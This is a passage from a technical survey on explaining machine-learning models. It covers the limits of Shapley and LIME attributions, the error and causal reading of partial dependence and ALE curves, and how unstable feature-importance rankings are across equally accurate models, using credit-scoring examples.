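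Bilodeau and colleagues drew LIME's samples from a normal distribution centred on each case, so LIME's better results in their experiments don't carry over to its default tabular software.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. If an applicant wants to know whether declaring less would lower the score, the lender can change the declared amount and rerun the model. For one feature, this traces part of the applicant's ICE curve.

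Getting the right answer can also take fewer model runs than computing an attribution. In the experiments, it took 20 runs per feature. The SHAP settings for tabular data, 500 sets of features with 100 background rows each, imply up to 50,000 runs per case.

Proving that a model ignores a feature is harder, because a reaction could hide between the tested values. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any rise of at least ε within a distance δ. If the output does rise by ε somewhere, it must stay above its starting level over a stretch 2ε/L wide. A random query hits that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so n queries detect the rise with probability

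1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and they never give a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance, and five are enough for 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance of detection per query is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries (the formula gives about 22,000). For 20 features, it would take over 200 million. They also prove that no black-box method can do much better in the worst case.

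Even these figures may be too low, because the formula assumes that the peak lies well inside the range. If the peak lies in a corner, half of the stretch for each feature falls outside the range, and ten features need about 22 million queries. Direct querying therefore works very well for a question about one or two features, but it is impractical as a guarantee about many at once unless the user knows more about the model.

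### Zero for the only feature that matters

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva use logic instead of statistics to challenge the reading of a zero attribution. They call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they examine whether an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one zero. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

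Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1, 1), the value of x1 guarantees a prediction of 1, whatever the value of x2. The average prediction is 0.75, and it rises to 1.25 when only x2 is known. Learning x1 first therefore adds 0.25, and learning it second subtracts 0.25. These average to zero, so x1 gets a Shapley value of zero, while x2 gets 0.25 despite being irrelevant to this prediction.

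*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives similar examples for continuous models whose output can change only at a limited rate, so the jumps between values do not cause the problem.

The arithmetic in these examples is correct. Whether they show a flaw in Shapley values depends on what the values are used for. The zero for x1 correctly averages two opposite contributions, and x2 does affect the model's output when x1 is 0. But a user who wants to know how changing each feature would affect this prediction gets the wrong answer for both.

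Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the value function with one that equals 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, x1 then gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. They compared the feature rankings from these corrected scores with those from SHAP on 11 data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but this overstates the result, because average overlap was near zero for handwritten digits but 0.84 for the iris flower data. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two scores measure different things.

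The corrected scores also have limits. They don't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. For numerical predictions, someone has to decide how much the prediction must change to count as different. A guarantee over all possible inputs also covers combinations such as pregnant men, though one version of the method checks only a sample of inputs.

### What extra knowledge restores

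The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result about a user who knows almost nothing else about the model. It no longer applies if the user knows that the model is linear. Knowing a limit on how steep the model can be is not enough in general, because the construction also works with such a limit. For example, models A and B are never steeper than 1.

Günther and colleagues study which assumptions about a model make explanations informative. They call an explanation *informative* if the functions that share both the prediction and the explanation for a case form a less complex class than all the functions that share the prediction. They measure a class's complexity by how well it can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even those with bounded slopes. Gradients become informative if the functions' slopes are also limited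 in how fast they can change.

This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' result that gradients work for tiny changes, because Günther and colleagues ask what we can learn from a gradient about the function elsewhere.

SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. This is because an interventional Shapley value depends only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can vary its predictions for other inputs without changing either. In another example, all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. Changing the model in the empty parts of the square changes the SHAP values without affecting any prediction on real cases, so the values give no information about the model's behaviour on those cases.

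In the positive results, an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity at all, so it may still not show which way the output would move if a feature changed. The negative results are about whole classes of functions, and a particular trained network may be far simpler than its class allows. Günther and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current explanations of single predictions are unlikely to satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, unless developers add information about the model.

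Another response is to drop one of the theorem's conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. It starts from very simple functions whose explanation is uncontroversial and adds their attributions to explain more complicated models.

Günther and colleagues prefer to add information to the explanation. A developer could report a gradient together with a limit on how fast it changes nearby. For the applicant at (2, 1), the slope of f with respect to the credit file is −1, and it rises by 2 per unit of the file. The slope stays negative until the file grows by 0.5, so any smaller increase is certain to lower the score.

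## From the model's curve to the data: estimation error and causal readings

Even if a larger credit file is certain to lower a model's score, it may not change the applicant's real chance of default. Scientists usually care about the real-world effect. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, mention machine-learning research on volunteer work, fish stocks and city reservoirs, where the model is only a means of learning about the world. In business research, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns against using SHAP or LIME to learn about the world.

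An effect curve has three versions. The *true curve* is what the method would give for the true function, E[Y | X = x]. The *model's curve* is what it would give for the fitted model with unlimited rows to average over. The *estimated curve* is the one plotted, which averages over the available rows. It can be an excellent estimate of the model's curve and still be far from the true curve.

Molnar and colleagues point out that the true function has no value at inputs that never occur, such as pregnant men, so there is sometimes no true partial dependence (PD) curve to estimate.

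### Four sources of error

Molnar and colleagues split the error of the model's PD curve into a bias and a variance, and noted that averaging over a finite sample adds more variance. Heiß and colleagues extended this to the estimated curve, and did the same for accumulated local effects (ALE). Let T(x) be the true curve, M(x) the model's curve and C(x) the estimated curve. Then

E[(C(x) − T(x))²] = (E[C(x)] − T(x))² + Var(E[C(x) | model]) + E[Var(C(x) | model)]

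The averages run over repeated training sets and over the rows that someone might use to draw the curve. The first term is the squared bias, which has two parts:

E[C(x)] − T(x) = E[C(x) − M(x)] + E[M(x) − T(x)]

That makes four sources of error:

| Error | Where it comes from | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bias | The learning method is wrong on average | Average error of the predictions, over the marginal distribution | Errors in the local differences, added up |
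| Estimation bias | The estimated curve is off-centre for this model | Zero on fresh rows | Comes from empty bins and from bin width |
| Model variance | Another training set gives another model | At most the average variance of the predictions | Limited by the variance of the local differences |
| Estimation variance | Another sample of rows gives another average | Falls as 1/n | Depends on the rows in each bin |

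If a learning method is right on average at every input, its PD curve is right on average too. Molnar and colleagues call the method's unbiasedness a critical assumption. It is a strong assumption because many methods are designed to allow some bias in exchange for more stable predictions. It must also hold at every input that PD uses, including the off-distribution ones.

The running example shows that a model can predict well and still have a very inaccurate PD curve. Suppose the truth is g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 0.2, and a learning method returns f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)². If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, the predictions have a mean squared error of only 0.08. But the centred PD curve of x1 differs from the true one by x1² − 1, so its mean squared error is 2, which is 25 times that of the predictions. The ALE curve differs from the true one by a tenth as much, so its mean squared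 error is 0.02.

### Rows and bins

The height of a PD curve at each grid value is the average of n predictions, one per row, so its variance is the variance of those predictions divided by n. For f at x1 = 2, the predictions have a variance of 11 across credit files, so the standard error of the height is about 0.10 with 1,000 rows and about 0.03 with 10,000.

An ALE curve uses each row in only one bin. If bin k has n_k rows, and the differences in that bin have variance σ_k², the errors of the bins add up to

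Σ σ_k² / n_k

where the sum runs over the bins up to x. (The random number of rows in each bin adds a little more.) With K equally full bins, n_k is n/K.

If a tree's prediction jumps by 1 at some value of x1, but only for half the rows, the variance of the jump across rows is 0.25. With 1,000 rows, PD's estimate of the average jump has a variance of 0.25/1,000. ALE with 40 bins uses only the 25 rows in the bin where the jump falls, so its estimate has a variance of 0.25/25, which is 40 times as large.

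Narrow bins are less of a problem when the model is smooth. If we halve the bin width, each difference is about half as large and its variance about a quarter as large. There are then twice as many bins with half as many rows each, so the variance of the accumulated effect stays about the same, as long as no bin is empty. The individual slopes do become noisier.

Heiß and colleagues tested the theory by computing curves directly from known formulas, with samples of 10 to a million rows. For a feature with interactions, PD's error fell roughly as 1/n, while ALE's error was closer to K/n in small samples and approached 1/n in large ones. For a feature without interactions, ALE's error dropped sharply once there were as many rows as bins.

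### Curves from fitted models

Their main experiment used three formulas, each with two extra features that had no effect:

- x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, with normal features and a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2.
- A standard test function with five independent uniform features, which includes a sine, a parabola and two straight lines.
- A formula from physics for the interference of two waves.

They added noise, drew 1,250 or 10,000 rows, and fitted two kinds of model: a sum of smooth spline curves with extra terms for pairs of features, and boosted trees (XGBoost). Each had a tuned version and one set up to overfit. They repeated every combination 30 times and compared the centred curves with the true ones at about 100 points.

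In the correlated setting, with 1,250 rows and curves drawn from the training data, the tuned models had these mean squared errors for x1:

| | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Boosted trees | 0.281 | 0.016 |

The true PD curve of x1 is a straight line with a variance of 1, and the boosted trees' PD curve missed it by more than a quarter of that variance. The same trees' ALE curve came close to the true ALE curve, which is x + 0.45x², ignoring the constant.

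Almost all of the 0.281 is bias. The PD curve's variance across the 30 repetitions was only about 0.011, so the trees' error was nearly the same every time. More data reduced the error slowly. With 10,000 rows, the error on validation data fell from 0.30 to 0.18 for PD and from 0.047 to 0.005 for ALE.

Extrapolation is the most obvious explanation for PD's larger error in the correlated setting, because PD needs predictions in the empty corners and ALE doesn't. The order reversed in the second setting, where the features are independent and the true PD and ALE curves coincide: the tuned trees had a validation error for x1 of 0.04 with PD and 0.14 with ALE. But the two settings also have different formulas, and the study did not isolate the cause, since no experiment changed only the correlation or measured the predictions in the corners separately. The spline model also had an advantage in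 the correlated setting, since its terms for single features and pairs have the same form as the true formula.

The model with the best test score doesn't necessarily have the most accurate curves. With 10,000 rows, the overfitted trees predicted worse than the tuned ones, yet their PD curve for x1 had a validation error of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the tuned trees. For x2, the tuned trees had the lower error, at 0.12 compared with 0.27.

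### Which rows to use

Analysts disagree about whether to draw effect curves from the training data or from rows the model hasn't seen. Unseen rows are better in theory, because the proof that PD has no estimation bias requires them. Heiß and colleagues compared three options: training on all the rows and drawing the curve from the same rows, training on 80% and drawing it from the other 20%, and five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation trains five models, draws each one's curve from the fifth of the data it didn't see, and averages the curves.

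Any bias from reusing the training data was negligible, even for overfitted models. The smaller number of rows in the validation set mattered more, particularly for ALE. A fifth of 1,250 rows is 250, which leaves two or three rows per bin with about 100 bins, and some bins will be empty by chance. These are the variances for x1 in the second setting, with 1,250 rows and overfitted trees:

| | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
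|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| ALE | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

Heiß and colleagues therefore consider the training data safe to use and often preferable, and recommend cross-validation as a robust alternative, especially if the model may be overfitted. They tested only two kinds of model on a handful of features, so the advice is less certain for data sets with many features. It doesn't apply to permutation importance, which measures a loss and needs unseen rows.

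Cross-validation also changes what the curve describes, because it averages the curves of five models, none of which is the one in use. That is good for a scientist who wants the true curve, but a bank's validator has to draw the curve of the model the bank will run.

### Bands from refitted models

Many published PD plots have a shaded band around the curve, whose meaning varies. The simplest kind is computed with the model held fixed and includes only the error from averaging over a sample of rows. It shrinks towards zero as more rows are used, however unstable the model is.

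Molnar and colleagues also want the band to cover the variation between models. Their procedure is:

1. Draw a random part of the data, n1 rows, and train a new model on it.
2. Draw the model's PD curve from the n2 rows left over.
3. Repeat this about 15 times and average the m curves.
4. At each x, compute the variance s² of the m curves, and take (1/m + n2/n1) · s² as the variance of the average.
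5. Add and subtract the matching multiple of the standard error, using a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

The usual formula, s²/m, would underestimate the variance in step 4 because the refitted models share much of their data and so resemble one another. With 15 refits, each on 632 of 1,000 rows, the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

In simulations with linear models, trees and random forests, Molnar and colleagues counted how often a 95% band contained the learning method's average curve. With fresh data for each refit, it did so 95% of the time. With resampled data, it did so 33% to 59% of the time without the correction and 80% to 98% with it. Molnar and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 refits, because further refits keep narrowing the band although the data contain no new information.

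Some models come with their own standard errors. For a correctly specified linear model, bands built from these contained the true PD curve only about 35% of the time, because they left out the error from averaging over rows. This is less serious than it sounds, because most readers care about the curve's slope. A linear model has no interactions, so the omitted error moves the whole curve up or down without changing that slope.

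Molnar and colleagues tried the method on real data, using random forests to predict heart disease in 918 patients. In the M plot for age, the curve from a single forest had a bump at around 50, which a reader might take for a medical finding. The average curve from 15 forests was smoother there and had a wider band, so at least part of the bump came from the fitting.

Even a perfect band of this kind surrounds the learning method's average curve, which may not be the true curve. For the boosted trees in the correlated setting, the PD curve's typical bias was about 0.52, while its standard deviation between repetitions was about 0.11, so a narrow band would have been in the wrong place. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) builds its bands from a collection of near-optimal models instead of refits, but these models can also share a bias.

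### How far a curve can move

Bands describe ordinary sampling variation. Baniecki and colleagues looked for limits that hold for any change in the data or the model, including a deliberate one. Suppose predictions never exceed B in absolute value, and someone replaces the rows behind the curve while the model stays the same. Then the PD curve can move at any point by at most

2B · d

where d is the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of the other features. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If someone swaps 10% of the rows, d is at most 0.1. For a model that predicts probabilities, B is 1, so the curve moves by at most 0.2. One can halve this limit by subtracting 0.5 from every prediction, which shifts both curves equally and reduces B to 0.5.

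The limit for an M plot has the same form, but d then compares the conditional distributions at that x. For ALE, the limit depends on the model's steepest slope, L, and on the distance from the start of the curve:

2L · (x − x_min) · d

Here d is the largest distance between the old and new conditional distributions at any value of the feature. The limit grows from left to right because ALE adds up its errors. It does not apply to trees, because their predictions jump and so no finite L exists.

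If the model changes and the data stay the same, a PD curve can move by at most the largest difference between the two models at any input. An M plot can move by at most the largest difference at inputs that occur in the data. If we exclude the 3 in 1,000 applicants whose two measures of debt differ by more than 1.34, f and g differ by at most 1.8, so their M plots also differ by at most 1.8. The PD curves for the whole population are 5 apart at x1 = 2. The limit for ALE depends on how much the slopes of the two models differ where there are data.

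These are worst cases, so Baniecki and colleagues also attacked real curves. They used a search algorithm to alter the data so that the curve of a fixed neural network moved as far as possible. The algorithm could usually change the curve drastically on 768 medical records, but it often had little effect on a synthetic data set of 5,000 rows. PD curves were more robust on average than M plots.

Baniecki and colleagues then added random noise to the networks' weights, one layer after another, on six data sets. PD curves and M plots changed a good deal, but ALE curves often changed much less. They count this against ALE, since a curve that barely changes when the model's weights do may reveal little about the model. An analyst who chooses a method only for its stability could easily choose the wrong one.

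### When a PD curve is a causal effect

So far, the true curve has described only what goes with what. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that PD shows association and not cause and effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, are more permissive, because PD has exactly the same form as a well-known formula from causal inference. Judea Pearl's *back-door adjustment* gives the average outcome if someone sets X1 to x in the world:

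E[Y | do(X1 = x)] = ∫ E[Y | X1 = x, X2 = x2] p(x2) dx2

The right-hand side is the PD curve of the true function. If a model predicts well enough to stand in for that function, its PD curve estimates the effect of an intervention, provided that:

- No other feature in the model is an effect of X1.
- The other features account for every common cause of X1 and the outcome. In Pearl's terms, they block every *back-door path*, a chain of causal links that connects X1 to the outcome and begins with an arrow into X1.
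- Setting X1 to a value has the same result as finding it there.
- Every combination of values in the average can occur, which is the extrapolation problem again.

The data alone can't verify the first two conditions. Suppose x1 is the amount of fertiliser on a field, x2 is a second measurement, and the average yield is g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, with both features rescaled and a correlation of 0.9. There are no other common causes. The effect of one more unit of fertiliser depends on what x2 is:

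| What x2 measures | Total effect on yield | Slope of PD | Slope of M plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant height, which fertiliser increases | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Rainfall, which leads farmers to use more fertiliser | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Rainfall, but nobody recorded it | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Plant height is a *mediator*, because part of the effect of fertiliser passes through it. PD leaves that part out because it holds height fixed. Rainfall is a common cause, so holding it fixed is right. In the last row, the model's only input is x1, so its best prediction is 1.9x1, and no way of drawing the curve can recover the true effect. The data are identical in the first two rows, so choosing the right curve requires knowledge of farming.

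Adding a feature to the model can make a causal reading less reliable. Suppose wealthy farmers buy more fertiliser and have better buildings, and a farm's price depends on its buildings and soil. Wealth and soil may be unrelated overall, but among farms with the same price, those with better buildings tend to have worse soil. A model that includes price but neither wealth nor soil would then link fertiliser to poor soil, and so to low yields, when no such link existed before price was added.

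### Houses, asthma and the weather

Zhao and Hastie found a mediator in the Boston Housing data. In the raw data, houses farther from the city's employment centres cost more, but in a random forest, the PD curve and most individual curves fall as distance increases, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that living near the centre brings other things that lower the price, such as more crime, and that people pay more for a short journey when those things are held fixed. The raw comparison estimates the total effect of location if nothing else in the data determines location, while the PD curve estimates the part that doesn't pass through the other features.

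Air pollution is a more promising case in the same data, because it probably doesn't cause the other features, such as the number of rooms or the distance to the centre. In PD curves from three kinds of model, the predicted price hardly changes until pollution reaches a certain level, and then it drops. If the other features cover all the common causes of pollution and price, the drop is an effect of pollution. But Zhao and Hastie say it could also come from a common cause that the data leave out, and they regard PD curves as a source of hypotheses that a proper study should test.

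They also cite a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where better care reduced their risk. The curve was correct about the patients in the data, but a hospital that used it to treat asthmatics as low-risk and send them home would remove the care that had protected them.

In later slides titled *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, Zhao (2024) distinguishes explaining the model from explaining the world. If the outcome is the model's own prediction, the condition about common causes holds automatically, for the reason Janzing and colleagues gave in defending interventional Shapley values.

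ALE also has a causal reading, but a narrower one. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the difference in ALE has the form of a *natural direct effect*, the average change in the outcome when X1 switches from 0 to 1 while X2 stays at the value it would have had with X1 at 0. For a continuous feature, ALE adds up many small effects of this kind. The causal reading requires that X1 and the outcome have no common cause, that X2 and the outcome have none beyond X1, and that nothing influences both X1 and X2. The last condition can fail even if the outcome is the model's prediction. This condition holds in the plant height example but not in the rainfall example, because rainfall influences fertiliser use.

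Zhao goes further and says that explanations of a black box are only really meaningful if they are causal. In one example, two independent features, X1 and X2, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model returns X2, so the curves for X1 are flat. But if X2 is in reality the product of X1 and a third quantity, changing the real X1 would flip X2 and therefore every prediction. The flat curve is accurate for a lender who must report which columns the model used, but it would mislead an applicant who plans to change their circumstances.

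Even when the causal diagram is known, a causal reading of a PD curve requires a good model. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars. Acceleration is plausibly an effect of the other features, such as weight and horsepower, so its PD curve could show a causal effect. All three curves were much flatter than the trend in the raw data, but the effect was positive in some and negative in others.

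## Equally accurate models with different explanations

The fuel-economy models differed in the effect they attributed to acceleration, and comparing their accuracy often can't resolve such a difference. When features carry much of the same information, models can rely on different features and still make nearly the same predictions.

Suppose the outcome in the running data is x1 + x2, the declared debt plus the debt on file. A model that returns 2x1 ignores the debt on file. Its error, X2 − X1, has variance 0.2, while the outcome has variance 3.8, so the model accounts for about 95% of the variance. A model that returns 2x2 ignores the declared debt and is equally accurate. The two models rank the features in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for its own model. If the features were independent, 2x1 would do no better than predicting the average.

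Noise makes it harder to choose between the models. If half the outcome's variance were noise, x1 + x2 would explain 50% of the variance and 2x1 about 47%.

Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts that Breiman noted that input features' scores varied between equally good models.

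### The range of importance over good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting a range instead of one model's importance score. The analyst chooses a class of models F, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and keeps every model that is nearly as accurate as the reference:

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

This set of models is called the *Rashomon set*. *Model class reliance* gives the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any model in the set. Fisher and colleagues usually measure importance as the loss after shuffling the feature divided by the loss before, but they also allow the difference between the two, which is ordinary permutation importance. For a linear model b1x1 + b2x2 in the running example, their formula for the difference gives x1 an importance of 2b1(1.9 − 0.9b2).

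| Model | Variance reproduced | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 | Importance of x1, redrawn given x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 | 95% | 7.6 | 0 | 0.76 |
| x1 + x2 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 2x2 | 95% | 0 | 7.6 | 0 |

Among linear models that reproduce at least 95% of the variance, the importance of x1 therefore ranges from about 0 to 7.6. Among those that reproduce at least 99%, it still ranges from 0.7 to 4.0.

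A low upper limit means no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A high lower limit means every good model relies heavily on it. In the running example, x1 and x2 both have a lower limit of about 0, so a reader might wrongly discard both, as with the scores from dropping and retraining. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids this problem by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together, which would show the importance of one feature falling as that of the other rises.

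The range of importance values also depends on the model class. When the model f, with its squared-gap term, is shifted down by 0.2, it is more accurate than 2x1, but the importance of x1 in f is about 13, far above the linear maximum. In a sufficiently flexible class, importance has no upper limit, because the models can differ by any amount where there are no data. Conditional redrawing, which Fisher and colleagues offer as an alternative, avoids this problem.

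They applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Within a class of smooth kernel models, they looked for those that predicted its ratings of defendants nearly as well as their reference model. Shuffling race and sex raised the loss of these models by at most 56%. Shuffling age, prior crimes and whether the charge was a felony raised it by 77% to 261%. The two ranges overlap slightly when sampling error is included.

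This range can describe COMPAS itself only if some good model in the class relies on the features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't check. In simulations where the true relationship was curved but the models were linear, the ranges were more reliable than ordinary bootstrap intervals under moderate curvature but failed under strong curvature. More data generally made these failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

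The range is also hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues showed how to calculate it for linear and kernel models but left neural networks as an open problem. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every near-optimal small tree and takes the minimum and maximum directly from that list. But the set of near-optimal models depends on the sample, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures computed over the set were also unstable.

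### Why one ranking can't fit every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned the Rashomon effect into a theorem about rankings. They start from a global importance score for each feature in each model, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
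- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The *Rashomon property* holds when, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model scores j higher and another scores k higher. When it holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say j. If it is stable, it also puts j first for the model that scores k higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

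In the running example, no single list can agree with both 2x1 and 2x2. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The slogan "pick two" is slightly wrong, because faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. By the definition above, a tie is unfaithful to any model that scores the two features differently. Giving up completeness helps only if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses the model's order.

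The theorem matters only where the Rashomon property holds. This is easy to prove when swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, including their relationship with the outcome. Swapping those features inside a model then reverses their importance without changing the model's accuracy. For example, the model 2x1 becomes 2x2.

Real features are rarely so symmetrical, and the paper reports contradictory results on how much asymmetry restores a stable order. In one experiment, with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the *flip rate* (how often retraining reverses the order of a pair) is 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. In another experiment with the same correlation and difference, the flip rate is zero.

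### What depends on how trees split

The impossibility proof needs only the Rashomon property. The paper's estimates of how unevenly each kind of model divides the credit need much more.

For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues assume that the feature chosen for the first split absorbs the signal it shares with its correlates, leaving later trees to fit the remainder. They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The first feature's importance then exceeds that of an equally useful correlate by a factor of

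1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.9 this is 5.3, but the measured ratio of split counts was about 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. A correction for how little of a feature one split can capture fits the one-split trees fairly well. At depth 3, the ratio hardly depended on the correlation. Lean can confirm that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy them.

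For the lasso, the paper gives an infinite ratio at any positive correlation, on the grounds that the lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest. This claim is too strong. With unlimited data from the running example, a lasso would give x1 and x2 equal coefficients, because the problem is symmetrical and has only one solution. The lasso tends to drop all but one of a group of correlated features in finite samples, especially when the features are nearly identical.

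Random forests grow their trees independently, so uneven choices should average out and the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees increases. This argument is informal, and Caraker and colleagues tested neither the lasso nor the forest result. A ratio close to 1 makes flips less important but doesn't prevent them.

### How often rankings flip

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They called a data set unstable if any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 flipped order in more than 10% of the models. By this measure, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

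They regard 68% as a lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But the opposite error is also likely in large data sets. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so if 50 such pairs were independent, at least one would almost certainly cross it. The count also includes flips between features that barely matter. The survey therefore shows that some instability is common, but not that the top-ranked feature changes in two-thirds of data sets.

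In one severe case, from data on breast tumours, two measures of size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Part of the instability in that experiment came from using a different test set for each model. With the training and test data fixed, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the same data. For neural networks, 87% of pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Random error in estimating the SHAP values explained little of this instability. When the researchers explained one fixed network repeatedly, at most 11% of pairs were unstable.

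Correlation between two features isn't enough to make their order of importance flip between models. In a set of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important as credit history length, and the order never flipped. Flips can also occur without randomness in training. With random sampling of rows and columns turned off, all 50 boosted-tree models were identical, but the flips returned when each model was trained on a different 80% of the rows.

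### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training perhaps 25 models with different seeds, calculating each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averaging the results across models. If the difference between two features' averages is small compared with its standard error, the analyst reports a tie.

The tie is essential. For two exactly interchangeable features, the difference between the averages is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many models go into them, so forcing an order would still amount to a coin flip. Averaging alone helps when there is a real difference to find. The number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time is about

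2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is its standard deviation between models. For the two tumour measurements this is about 120. Averaging 25 models reduced their flip rate only from 45% to 30%. The paper also reports a rate of zero for 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models to draw on, so there was just one possible average.

Two features may also tie because the analyst trained too few models to detect a difference, so a tie doesn't prove that they are equally important.

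The other drawback is that the average may not describe any model. In the running example, the permutation importance of x1 is 7.6 in 2x1 and 0 in 2x2, so the average is 3.8. In x1 + x2, the model that averages their predictions, it is 2. The average also does not show that good models can leave out either feature, which the range from model class reliance would show.

### One model or the data

For an auditor examining one deployed model, this instability is not an error. If the model returns 2x1, it relies entirely on the declared debt, even if an equally accurate model returns 2x2.

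Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking. But they argue that an audit for reliance on a stand-in for a protected trait, such as postcode for race, can be a coin flip, because two auditors may reach opposite conclusions. Their auditors examine models trained with different seeds, and one model may really rely on the postcode more than the other. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same method should agree, apart from sampling error. The randomness comes from training, so an auditor should repeat the audit after each retraining.

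One model's ranking of worst perimeter above worst area cannot support a claim about the data, because another seed would reverse it almost half the time. Averaging over seeds is a reasonable start, but all those models learn from the same rows, and a new sample might reverse the ranking. A scientist therefore also needs to refit on resampled data, as for the bands around effect curves, and should probably report the two measurements as a group.

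### The reasons on a credit notice

The reason a lender gives for refusing a loan can depend on which model it uses. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal differed between models. They recommend averaging across the models, so that a notice might give income and the debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons.

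That would make the notice stable but not necessarily accurate. For an applicant with a declared debt of 2 and a credit-file value of 1, the model 2x1 gives a score of 4 and attributes all of it to the declared debt, while the model 2x2 gives a score of 2 and attributes all of it to the file. If the lender refuses scores above 3, the choice of model determines the loan decision as well as its explanation.

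Suppose the lender uses the model 2x1 and refuses an applicant. The averaged attributions are 2 for the declared debt and 1 for the file, so a notice based on them would cite both. But the model doesn't use the file, and the American rule requires reasons that the lender actually scored. Correcting an error in the file would not change the applicant's score. The single model's attribution is therefore the right one for this decision, even if retraining would change it.

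A lender who wants its reasons to stay the same after retraining can base decisions on the average of the models' predictions. Interventional Shapley values are additive, so the averaged attributions, 2 and 1, are exactly those of the averaged model, x1 + x2. The notice would then be accurate as well as more stable, but the lender would have to run and validate every model in the average.

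## Testing an explanation against the model

Averaging models can make a lender's reasons more stable, but the reasons are accurate only if the attributions describe the averaged model correctly. Most attributions are estimates, based on sampled feature sets or a local regression, so someone has to check them. This is hard because lenders use explanations to find out what a model relies on, and they rarely have a known correct answer to compare them with.

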